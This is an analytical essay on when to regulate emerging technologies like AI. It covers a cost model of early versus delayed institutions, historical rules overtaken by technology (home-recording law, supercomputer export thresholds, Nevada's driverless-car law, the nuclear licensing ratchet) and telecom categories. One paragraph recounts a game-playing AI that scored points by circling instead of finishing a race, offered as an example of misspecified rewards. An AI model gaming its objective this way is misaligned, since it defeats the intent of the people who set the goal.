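Building capacity alone gives the smallest loss whenever a bad mandate would last between about 4 and 45 years, but this result depends heavily on the two fractions. If capacity saved only a quarter of the lead time, the loss would be 13 at *q* = 0.05, slightly more than from waiting. Capacity has to save more than a third of the lead time to do better than waiting at that value of *q*. The EU spent about three of the AI Act's seven years agreeing on the text, and trained staff have a limited ability to speed up a parliament. Saving three quarters therefore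 looks optimistic, though saving more than a third seems achievable.

The model makes waiting look too good in one respect, because legislators who write a mandate in a crisis can also get it wrong. If late mandates fit no more often than early ones, waiting is always worse, since it brings at least the same loss from misfit plus the 12. At *q* = 0.05, waiting is better only if late mandates fit more than 80% of the time, against 50% for early ones. Legislators might reach that rate after watching the technology for a few years, but a frightened legislature with no expert staff probably would not.

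*M* also has to combine things as different as the burden on companies, the wasted effort and whatever danger the bad mandate misses. A regulator with an outdated threshold may still receive incident reports and employ people who notice trouble, which would make *M* small. But if the public and the companies wrongly assume that the regulator is controlling the danger, *M* could exceed *H*.

Finally, harm in the model stops once the institution opens. Suppose each year without an institution also brings a 1% chance of a permanent loss worth 1,000. That adds 10 to the yearly harm and raises the total loss from waiting to 52, far more than the loss from building early, even at *q* = 0.05. People who disagree about such a permanent loss will therefore disagree about timing, even if they agree on everything else in the model. This result also depends on the institution preventing the permanent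 loss, which it might not do if its early mandate is aimed at the wrong danger.

### What capacity costs developers

Winter and Bullock say that their policies would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies". Their example is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and abandoned after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. They describe the total burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months.

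The email was only the first step. The proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would have required companies above a technical threshold to notify the department every quarter of relevant work they had done or planned for the next six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed. The law firm Paul Weiss wrote in *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* that a notification could lead to detailed follow-up questions. Another firm, Baker Botts, noted in *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* (2024) that companies would have 30 days to answer. The department wanted to know about cybersecurity, who held each model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make biological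 weapons.

Answering would have taken lawyers, engineers and security staff some time each quarter. That is still a small cost for a company that spends $100 million or more on training a model, and much of the information would come from work it had already done. Winter and Bullock add that the affected companies did not object to the basic idea in their comments on the proposal. Bullock (2026), restating the argument in July, claims only that such steps have no "significant cost to innovation", which is easier to defend. Independent audits would cost more, as the original essay admits, and a long series of small duties could add up.

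The proposal also shows why capacity carries some misfit cost, since even a reporting duty needs a threshold, which can go out of date.

### How faster AI changes the choice

AI progress in 2026 has made the harm from having no institution harder to dismiss. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws, many of them critical, that the software's makers didn't know about. They note that it would probably have been legal to release a model with similar abilities to the public without warning. Engineers at some leading labs also reported that AI was writing most of the code for its successors, so *H* could rise quickly.

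There is no obvious reason for lead times to shrink at the same rate. An agency can use AI to analyse evidence and draft rules, but hiring, public comment and lawsuits would still take time. If *L* stays at four years while developers release stronger models every few months, far more can change before an institution opens, so an early guess is less likely to fit and *p* falls.

If AI progresses quickly, even an institution started early may not be ready in time. The model counted no harm during the four years the government spent building its early institution, which is right only if the danger arrives after those years. If the danger arrives after two years and *q* = 0.1, the cost of building early rises to 16 because society goes two years without protection, while waiting still costs 12. Building capacity alone would cost 8 if the government had completed two of its three years of preparation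 when the danger arrived.

If the harm also doubled each year, from 3 to 6, 12 and 24, total losses would be 45 with waiting, 19 with building early and 11 with building capacity alone. Either early start would avoid the two worst years. Building capacity alone would do so with fewer guesses about AI written into law, provided that the legislature then passed the remaining rules within a year.

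## Single rules overtaken by the technology they named

In the worked model, bad mandates had a yearly chance of being corrected, but there was no data on how large that chance is. The histories of individual rules give a rough estimate of it, since they record when a rule stopped working and when somebody fixed it.

### Purpose, proxy and effect

A rule has a purpose, such as keeping powerful computers away from weapons designers. Its text usually relies on a proxy, a term or number that officials can check more easily than the purpose. Its effect depends on how agencies and courts apply the text. In *The governance misspecification problem*, Winter and Bullock use "misspecification" for cases where a rule fails its purpose because its proxy does not track that purpose.

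They borrowed the term from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, but rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. It scored best by driving in circles to collect the same bonuses again and again, crashing into other boats and never finishing the course.

The standard legal example is H. L. A. Hart's rule of "no vehicles in the park". Hart, a legal philosopher, used it to show that a word can have a clear core, such as cars, and a doubtful margin, such as bicycles. Misspecification is a separate problem that depends on the rule's purpose. If the rule is meant to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it also bans electric cars. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can still carry in a loudspeaker. A rule can be both at once. The vehicle ban would still allow a diesel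 generator, so it is under-inclusive for fumes as well.

Some misfit is worth accepting. Frederick Schauer, the philosopher from whom Winter and Bullock take these two terms, points out that a speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. But drivers can follow it and police can enforce it more consistently than an order to "drive safely". The misfit becomes a problem when it grows because the technology has changed but the rule's wording has not.

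Winter and Bullock describe six historical cases, which they call representative. They chose the cases to illustrate misspecification, so the cases cannot support their claim that rules on new technologies are "often misspecified". The four below are useful mainly for showing how each error arose and how long it lasted.

### A music law written for tape

American record companies and makers of recording equipment disagreed for years about whether people could lawfully copy music at home. Digital recording made the dispute more serious because a copy of a digital copy sounds almost as good as the original. Congress settled the dispute with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which let consumers copy music for private use but required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies.

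Congress wrote the Act's definitions expecting digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes. The duties applied to a "digital audio recording device", which meant a machine designed or marketed mainly to copy a "digital musical recording". That term meant an object that held only sounds and material incidental to them. A compact disc qualified, but a computer's hard drive did not because it also held programs.

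Digital tape never caught on with the public, and music moved to computers instead. The Rio, a portable player, held around an hour of music in MP3 files copied from a computer. The record companies' trade association sued its maker, Diamond, which had paid no royalties and had not built the copy-control system into the player. In June 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Diamond. Judge O'Scannlain (1999) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that the Rio could copy only from hard drives, so it did not copy "digital musical recordings" and was not a "digital audio recording device".

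The trial court had worried that excluding hard drives "would effectively eviscerate" the Act, since any manufacturer could escape it by passing music through a computer. Winter and Bullock attribute this worry to the appeals court, but that court was much less troubled. O'Scannlain wrote in its opinion that the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole". Diamond, which had produced a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations over the Act, said the exclusion was a deliberate compromise, without which the computer industry would have fought the bill. If that is right, Congress did not overlook computers, though it guessed wrong about tape.

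The two sides also disagreed about the Act's purpose. Winter and Bullock stress the aim of preventing serial copying, and by that standard the Act failed completely. The court thought the Act's main purpose was to protect private copying, which the Rio made easier. When rival industries negotiate a law, it may have no single purpose for its proxy to track.

Nobody amended the definition, so later players such as the iPod were also exempt from the royalties. A wider definition would have brought in those royalties but would not have controlled copying, because the Act's method was also out of date. MP3 files generally carried no codes showing their copyright status, so the required system would have treated each one as an original.

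### Supercomputers and a number that kept rising

The United States restricted exports of supercomputers to stop other countries from using them to develop nuclear weapons and missiles. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991) defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This definition assumed that dangerous computing power came in single machines and that theoretical speed measured it fairly.

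Both assumptions were reasonable at the time. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) reports that the world had only a few supercomputers before the 1990s, and American firms made almost all of them. But by 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1991 threshold.

Officials could raise the threshold quickly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) took effect the day it was published, without the usual public comment, because the law exempts military and foreign affairs functions from that procedure. The figures from 1996 on are for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia.

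| Change | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1991 figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 1 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

Winter and Bullock say the rise to 85,000 came in 2000, but the US Department of State (2001) reports that President Clinton announced it on 10 January 2001.

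Even with these changes, the controls sometimes caught ordinary products. A lower threshold of 2,000 MTOPS applied to military buyers and to advance notice of sales. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes how the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, counted as a supercomputer in 1999. Apple could not export it freely to about 50 countries until the government raised the lower threshold to 6,500 MTOPS in early 2000.

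Meanwhile, engineers had learned to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that worked on parts of one problem at the same time. An advisory committee told the Commerce Department in May 1999 that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. A buyer could therefore assemble a restricted amount of computing power from unrestricted machines. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office called the controls ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000), when the threshold was 28,000 MTOPS. Government experts and industry representatives told the auditors that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure even for single machines. It depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast a machine could retrieve data from memory.

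Raising the threshold solved neither problem, and the officials who kept it up to date no longer had much idea what it measured. They chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so the number reflected the market more than the danger. The law required the president to consider every significant military use of computers at the new level, but GAO found that the report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known uses.

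Winter and Bullock overstate the case when they say that anyone with a supply of weaker computers can easily exceed any limit by clustering them. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) cites an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found a cluster did not match a stand-alone machine. The State Department thought clustering had made control impossible, but GAO noted that countries of concern had struggled to build computers in the range that the 2002 increase allowed them to buy, so the old limit was probably still having some effect.

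The government had heard doubts about MTOPS long before it replaced the measure. *Building on the Basics*, a study it commissioned in 1995, found that the government could not effectively control exports of some computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study for offering no empirical evidence of this, which may have made the study's warnings easier to set aside.

In 1997 Congress made the measure harder to drop by passing a defence act that required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to countries such as China. The president could raise that level only by justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. As with the ozone standard in the Clean Air Act, Congress had copied into statute a number from a rule that officials expected to change. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported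 ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the act required them. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) credits the fix to a panel of specialists that the Commerce Department convened in 2004, which agreed on a new formula. The countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum that coordinates export controls, adopted the formula in December 2005. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into American rules in April 2006, nearly seven years after the advisory committee's report on clusters.

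The harm done in those seven years is hard to estimate. American firms lost some sales and spent time on licences for machines that were no longer special. Agencies told GAO in 1998 that they had no evidence of countries secretly upgrading exported computers beyond the limit, but nobody was systematically checking what countries of concern did with their machines. An AI compute threshold could fail in the same way if officials kept raising the number after training compute had stopped being a good indicator of danger.

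### Nevada's driverless cars

In June 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, by 20 votes to 1 in the Senate and 36 to 6 in the Assembly (Nevada Legislature, *NV AB511*, 2011). The law covered vehicles that used "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates" to drive themselves without a human's active intervention. It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings".

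The legislators assumed that only a fully driverless car would fit this description, but many new cars already had systems that could briefly take control to avoid a collision. Commentators soon pointed out that the law might put these cars under the burdensome rules meant for driverless ones. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had praised the bill in April but was already uneasy about the definition (Stanford CIS, 2011).

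It is debatable whether the law covered ordinary cars, since it required satellite positioning, which automatic braking does not need. A driverless car could also have fallen outside the law by navigating some other way. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles, which had to apply the law, dealt with both problems. Its first draft, *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2011), appeared in October, less than four months after the law passed, and replaced satellite positioning with "other technology". In the final regulation, the department said it would read "autonomous vehicle" to exclude driver assistance such as emergency braking and adaptive cruise control.

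Nevada's legislature kept the provision and amended it in 2013 and 2017, according to the history printed with the Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.030* (2020), although Winter and Bullock write that the state had to repeal the law. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 482A.025* (2014) contains an exclusion for driver assistance much like the agency's. The flawed wording therefore stayed in the statute for about two years, though the agency's reading made it mostly harmless before then. Winter and Bullock name no driver or carmaker penalised under it, so it probably caused some uncertainty and a good deal of redrafting.

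### Nuclear weapons "in orbit"

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The wording suits a weapon that circles the planet until it is used. The Soviet Union's Fractional Orbital Bombardment System would instead launch a missile onto an orbital path and bring it down on its target before it completed one circuit.

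Winter and Bullock hold that a weapon counts as being in orbit only after it has completed a full circuit of the planet, so the system did not break the treaty. But it could evade the radars the United States relied on to detect a missile attack, which for a time gave the Soviet Union a possible first-strike advantage.

The United States removed the advantage by expanding its early-warning system. Negotiators took twelve years to agree on better wording. In 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles", but the ban was part of the SALT II arms treaty, which never entered into force, so the gap in the law outlasted the military problem.

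This case is a weaker example of an obsolete rule than the others. According to Winter and Bullock, the Soviet plans became clear shortly after the treaty was made, so technology had little time to overtake it. One party exploited a gap in the treaty, and closing that gap by treaty required that party's consent.

### Broad wording and the power to repair it

More general wording could have kept the Audio Home Recording Act from becoming outdated, but general wording also causes problems. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress banned the distribution of any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part" designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. One of the law's architects said the provision targeted "black boxes", physical decoders with almost no lawful use. The boxes never arrived, because pirates used software. Courts applied the ban to the software, and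 even to links to websites that offered it, despite objections that computer code is protected speech.

Winter and Bullock count this as misspecification too, because Congress banned more than it meant to. But the broad list also kept the law working despite a wrong guess about hardware, whereas the 1992 Act's careful definitions left it useless once people stopped buying tape. Drafters who cannot foresee a technology can still choose whether to risk a law that bans too much or one that becomes obsolete.

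In each of these cases a rule failed, but the institutions behind the rules mostly kept working. Nevada's motor vehicle department narrowed a bad definition within months because it had the power to interpret that definition. The Commerce Department could change a number in a day, but it needed a panel of experts and an international agreement to change the unit of measurement. Neither agency had to change its purpose or replace its staff, which would probably have taken longer.

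## Nuclear licensing in the United States and the ratchet claim

Collingridge drew heavily on nuclear power for his dilemma, and critics of early regulation still use American reactor licensing as a warning. They tend to combine two complaints. One is that the government wrote its rules around one type of reactor and then froze them, which kept out other designs. The other is that officials kept adding requirements until even ordinary reactors cost too much to build. These complaints need separate evidence, because rules that kept growing were not frozen, and frozen rules might have stayed cheap to meet.

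### Rules fitted to water-cooled reactors

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting the industry and keeping it safe. The AEC issued its reactor licensing rules, called Part 50, in 1956. Almost all American power reactors since then have been light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel, and the AEC and its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), fitted Part 50 to them. Much of the detail was added well after 1956. The general design criteria, for example, date from 1971, when utilities had already ordered dozens of water-cooled plants. The rules' assumption of water cooling therefore reflected what companies were already building more than an early guess.

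A company with another design, such as a reactor cooled by gas or molten salt, had to seek an exemption from each requirement that made no sense for that design. The rules did not ban such reactors, but exemptions took time and were not guaranteed. The NRC had been thinking about the problem for decades. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) traces the work to a 1986 policy statement.

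| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1956 | The AEC issues Part 50 |
| 1986 | The NRC publishes a policy statement on advanced reactors |
| 1989 | The NRC adds Part 52, which allows advance approval of designs and sites and a single licence to build and operate |
| 2007 | The NRC studies whether it could base licensing on risk and performance |
| 2019 | Congress orders a "technology-inclusive" framework by the end of 2027 |
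| 2020 | The NRC endorses a risk-based method for reactors that do not use water |
| 2024 | The NRC proposes Part 53 |
| 2026 | The NRC issues Part 53 |

Part 52 changed the order of the paperwork and left most of the technical requirements alone, so designs without water cooling still needed exemptions.

The NRC could have written a better rule without a new statute, because the Atomic Energy Act lets it "make, promulgate, issue, rescind, and amend" its own regulations, as the agency noted in an October 2026 rule. Because of this delegation, the assumption about water was in regulations, which are easier to change than statutes, but it lasted anyway, probably because hardly anyone was asking for a change. Utilities proposed no new plants in the 1980s, so the NRC had few applicants with unusual designs and little reason to spend years writing rules for them. The rules may also have kept developers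 away, and the record is not enough to separate the two explanations. An AI regulator could likewise miss an outdated category because it would hear mostly from companies whose products already fit the existing ones.

### What Part 53 changes

Under Part 50, the NRC prescribes many of the features a plant must have. Under Part 53, the applicant proposes measures of risk and shows by analysis that the design meets them. The main tool is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), this analysis mostly plays a supplementary role under the older rules but is central under Part 53 to classifying equipment and planning for emergencies and security.

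Part 53 leaves out the general design criteria. It accepts "functional containment", in which several barriers, such as coatings on the fuel, can replace a single airtight building. Companies can use analysis to set the number of operators, load fuel at the factory, and let a plant's output follow demand automatically, which Part 50 does not allow. They can also try to justify a site in a more populated area. Part 53 keeps some fixed numbers, including a dose limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site in the accidents a plant must be designed to withstand.

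These changes bring the text of the rule closer to its purpose by making it depend less on proxies. They also require more expertise from the regulator than the older prescriptions, which were cruder but easier to check. A risk estimate for a reactor that nobody has operated rests on assumptions, and the NRC's staff have to know enough to challenge them.

Part 53 is optional, and Parts 50 and 52 remain in force. That probably made it easier to adopt, because no existing plant had to change anything. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that NRC officials expect to approve designs in 18 months or less and that application costs could fall by half or more, though they made these forecasts before anyone could apply. In a 2023 draft analysis, the NRC estimated that with one applicant, it and the industry would together save $53.6 million to $68.2 million, but that was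 for an earlier version of the rule, and some parties had called earlier versions unusable. Morgan Lewis adds that the NRC had already approved some applications that used Part 53's central method. The rule may therefore mainly spare applicants from requesting exemptions, and allow few reactors that could not have been licensed before.

### How new requirements reached unfinished plants

The ratchet complaint is about the reactors that Part 50 did fit. Under Part 50, a company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary safety report, and it need not have finished the design. While building, it applies for an operating licence with a final safety report. NRC staff can ask for changes at either stage, and companies routinely agree because refusing puts the licence at risk. If the NRC adopts a new requirement between the stages, the company might have to redesign or tear out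 something already installed.

*Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) uses licensing records to place the turning point around 1970. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statements. Reactor licensing stopped for 18 months. Construction permits issued before the ruling had taken an average of 14 months to review. Those under review at the time took 40 months, and later ones took 33. For operating licences, the average rose from 21 months before the ruling to 46 for those under review when it was issued. But review times had already begun to rise in the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain the whole increase.

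The AEC's staff also published regulatory guides, which recommend ways to comply. They issued 36 new ones in 1973, and the NRC's staff revised 30 in 1978. Benson cautions that many of the early guides may have explained rules that already existed. But the agencies also imposed new requirements. In 1972 the AEC opened hearings on the systems that keep a reactor's core cool in an accident. The hearings lasted eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony, after which the AEC applied new criteria even to reactors it had already licensed. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC paused licensing until February 1980. It then imposed hundreds of new requirements on plants in operation and under construction.

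The NRC has a "backfit" rule meant to restrain this. A backfit is a change that the agency requires in a plant after approving it. The AEC adopted the first backfit rule in 1970, without a cost test. The NRC wrote a stricter one in 1985 and reissued it in 1988 after a court struck it down. Staff must now show that a backfit would add substantially to safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. The cost test does not apply when a plant needs the change to reach an adequate level of protection or to comply with an existing rule. Utilities had finished most of the country's reactors by 1988, so the stricter rule came too late to affect most of what those reactors cost. The rule also does not make old requirements easier to remove, and it gives little protection to companies that have yet to apply.

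### "As low as reasonably achievable"

One requirement seems to contain a ratchet of its own. The NRC limits the annual radiation dose from a nuclear plant to 100 millirem for members of the public (about ten chest X-rays) and 5,000 millirem for workers. Even below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, traces this principle to the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any extra dose, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Researchers struggle to test this at low doses because they cannot easily tell whether radiation or something else caused a given cancer.

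If every reduction in radiation dose does some good, as the linear no-threshold model assumes, the model alone gives no reason to stop reducing doses, and each improvement in shielding or filters makes a lower dose achievable. Justin Friedman, a nuclear consultant, calls the result a "moving target" in McDermott (2026), *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists answers that the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" allows trade-offs, and that people misread it as demanding the lowest possible dose at any cost.

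Lyman is right about the principle as written. A 1975 NRC guideline on releases from reactors valued each person-rem avoided at $1,000. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or of one millirem to each of a thousand people. A filter that cost $50,000 a year and avoided 20 person-rem would bring only $20,000 in benefits, so the operator could leave it out. The principle therefore lets operators stop reducing doses at some point, but that point depends on the dollar value assigned to a dose. Without such a calculation, an operator facing an inspector can rely only on the word "reasonably". Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, told McDermott that she had expected the NRC to define that word and keep the principle.

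In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA. President Trump had ordered it to revise its regulations wholesale in Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025. The dose limits would stay, and operators would have to take stricter precautions as doses approached them. The NRC expects doses to remain far below the limits, partly because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. It also proposed to raise a separate standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year, calculated as the dose to a hypothetical person living at the plant's boundary.

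Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, pointed out a difficulty with keeping the workers' limit at 5,000 millirem. The international recommendation is an average of 2,000. The NRC had once decided against adopting the lower figure because workers' actual doses were already lower, partly due to ALARA. Without ALARA, the case for leaving the limit so high weakens. A regulator that wants to remove an old requirement may therefore have to revisit others that it set on the assumption that the old one would stay.

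### Why construction costs rose

Requirements clearly multiplied, but it is much harder to show how much they added to the price of a plant. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt. It starts with the construction costs of 107 American plants, excluding interest. Costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. They rose within all four of the designs that utilities built most, although engineers had expected repetition to make each standard design cheaper. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

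They then took one common design, a Westinghouse reactor with four cooling loops, and used a US Department of Energy database to split its cost into 61 accounts. They calculated each account's share of the rise in the plant's total cost from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs made up 72% of the rise. These include head-office engineering, site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes, but not the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself.

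Much of the burden of regulation would appear in indirect costs, so the 72% figure doesn't prove that management was to blame and regulation was not. When a new rule forces a redesign, the company pays engineers and supervisors to do it. The Energy Department's 1988 explanation combined regulatory and management causes, listing the spread of safety rules, designs that kept changing in response, rework, rigid quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted from all this.

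To get closer to causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. For each material, the direct cost is roughly

cost = volume × (price of the material + hourly wages ÷ amount installed per hour).

Between 1976 and 1987, the dimensions of the building stayed constant, but productivity fell by about 40% for steel and 50% for concrete, which raised labour costs. The drop was steepest just after Three Mile Island. From 1987 to 2017, the design changed. Westinghouse's newer reactor uses natural air flow for emergency cooling, which required a free-standing steel shell five times as thick. This second period accounts for about 80% of the total cost increase since 1976.

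Finally, they assigned each change to a broader cause, using patents, journal papers and engineering judgement. About 30% of the rise in the containment building's direct cost from 1976 to 2017 came from what they call safety-related process interference, in which checks by inspectors and other on-site safety staff slowed the work. The rest came from research and redesign, and from a decline in workers' performance for other reasons. In a survey at six plants, for example, workers attributed 27% of their unproductive time to missing materials and tools.

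The 30% applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. Regulation's effect on the building could be larger than 30%, because Eash-Gates and colleagues count some of it under other causes. They class some of the quality-assurance work that followed NRC rules as research and redesign, along with the thicker shell that Westinghouse chose partly for safety. They also count low morale as a separate cause, even where constant rule changes had produced it. They acknowledge that they could not cleanly divide these categories into safety and non-safety.

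*It's the Regulation, Stupid*, a Breakthrough Institute essay whose author also co-wrote a widely cited 2016 study of reactor costs, attributes much more of the rise to regulation, based on the timing of two jumps in cost. Reactors completed under the rules that followed Calvert Cliffs (which the essay wrongly describes as a Supreme Court decision) cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took over two years longer to build. Those under construction during the Three Mile Island accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of plants completed before it. The essay also argues that regulation raised costs mainly by leading engineers to make reactor designs ever more complex, and much less through paperwork.

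Gradual causes, such as poor management, do not easily explain sudden jumps, so the timing is good evidence that regulation mattered, though it does not show how much. Utilities also built the plants they finished in the 1980s during a period of high interest rates and falling demand forecasts, when some companies suspended construction. The essay itself accepts that labour, materials and a lack of standard designs contributed. Regulation was probably a major cause of the American cost rise, but nobody has measured its share for whole plants.

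The jumps also only partly fit the ratchet theory. According to the essay, the usual account, in which new rules accumulate steadily, is wrong. One jump followed an accident, as the blame argument predicts, but the other followed a court's interpretation of a new environmental law.

### Other countries

France bought a Westinghouse design and developed its own reactor series from it. French costs rose with each new series, though more slowly than American costs. An earlier study that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite found savings when the same French firm built the same model again. Japan's costs stayed roughly stable from 1980 to 2011. According to the Breakthrough Institute, South Korea has the best-documented record of controlling costs with a standard design. Britain's costs rose despite standardisation.

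Water-cooled reactors became cheaper in some countries and more expensive in others, so the technology alone cannot have determined their cost. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. In France and South Korea, the state owned both the electricity system and the nuclear industry, so the same authorities could plan a long series of identical plants. China, Japan and South Korea have built reactors faster than the world median since 1990, but independently checked cost figures for them are scarce. Recent reactors in Finland and France ran far over budget under different regulators. Their design has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, which suggests that rising safety expectations added to costs outside the United States too.

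### What the rules gained

The ratchet might have been justified if it made reactors much safer. Benson compared how long reactors had waited for an operating licence with how many safety events they later reported to the NRC between 1984 and 2020. Most of these events were minor, such as an unplanned shutdown or a backup system that failed to start. After controlling for each reactor's technical features, age and circumstances, a 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer events a month. On that estimate, a reactor whose review took twice as long would report about a quarter fewer events.

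Benson does not claim to have shown that the longer reviews caused the difference. A utility that was more careful in general might have had both a slow application and a safer plant. The events are also much less serious than the disasters the rules exist to prevent, which are too rare to count in this way.

The Breakthrough Institute argues that the industry was already very safe. At Three Mile Island, two million people nearby received an average of about 2 millirem, and long-term studies found no detectable effect on their health. This is strong evidence that the accident did little harm. It is weaker evidence that the later rules were unnecessary, because the containment building that kept in most of the radioactive material was itself a safety requirement. At most, the evidence supports the claim that stricter licensing probably reduced minor failures, and nobody can say how much it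 cost per accident avoided.

### Whether early design was to blame

The requirements that made water-cooled reactors so expensive came after a new environmental law, public hearings and an accident. They were not part of the original design of Part 50, which suited those reactors. Politics added to the delay. Benson found that reviews took longer when a state government filed more documents in a licensing case, and that after 1971 states that were more liberal filed more documents in operating-licence cases. But in a 1979 study that Benson summarises, Linda Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the NRC staff's own doubts about safety. She found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of opponents' 103 substantive objections.

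The early decision to have the AEC both promote and regulate the nuclear industry may have mattered a great deal. It let critics plausibly accuse the agency of hiding doubts about safety, and the cooling hearings brought that accusation to national attention. Congress abolished the AEC and moved its safety duties to the NRC, which opened in 1975. The early mandate may therefore have led to harsher rules by destroying trust in the first regulator. This reading is reasonable but hard to test. The history also shows Congress correcting a basic flaw in a mandate about twenty years after creating it, before the accident at Three Mile Island.

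### How long the repair took

The assumption about water lasted much longer. Forty years passed between the NRC's policy statement on advanced reactors and Part 53. In the earlier worked model, a forty-year correction time would make building a full institution early look like a poor choice. However, we can't estimate the average correction time from one famous case, and exemptions kept the yearly harm lower than it would have been under an outright ban.

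The NRC moved fast once the political pressure was strong enough. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that in October the agency announced what it called the first major change to reactor regulations completed under Executive Order 14300. The rule lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors that the Energy Department or the military has authorised. The NRC had proposed it in April and received 136 comments, and the whole process took less than seven months. Newsroom America also reports that on 30 October the NRC finalised a rule meant to settle most contested licensing hearings in about a year. In November the NRC announced a rule that limits its independent committee of safety experts to novel or safety-significant questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*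 (2026).

Larger changes were still proposals when the trade press described them. They include a 553-page licensing overhaul, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, called possibly the most consequential in a generation. The NRC has also proposed a separate Part 57 for very small reactors.

Rules written this quickly can remove sound requirements along with obsolete ones, and it will take years of operating experience to tell which kind the NRC has removed. The NRC drafted Part 53 more slowly and carefully, over more than five years that included a four-month comment period and more than a dozen public meetings of the safety committee. Even so, the NRC (2026) finished almost two years before the deadline Congress had set. The technical work evidently needed less than a decade, so for most of the forty years the obstacle was probably that nobody with authority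 over the NRC had insisted on getting it done.

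## Telephone-era categories and the internet

The NRC kept its assumption about water-cooled reactors for decades, probably because few people pressed it to change. In American telecommunications, by contrast, companies and campaigners pressed constantly for change. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) changed its position on the internet each time the White House changed parties and the new president's party gained a majority on the commission, but the categories in the statute stayed the same.

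### How the 1934 Act sorts services

Congress created the FCC in the Communications Act of 1934, which covers different kinds of service in separate parts called titles. Title II covers telephone and telegraph companies, and Title III covers radio. Congress added Title VI, on cable television, in 1984. Title I contains definitions and general powers, and puts hardly any duties on companies.

Title II treats telephone companies as common carriers, businesses that offer to carry goods, passengers or messages for anyone who pays, as ferries and railways do. Congress took much of Title II from an 1887 law on railways. A carrier must serve customers on reasonable request, charge "just and reasonable" prices, and avoid unreasonable discrimination between customers. The 1934 Act also made carriers file their prices with the FCC and get its permission before building or abandoning a line.

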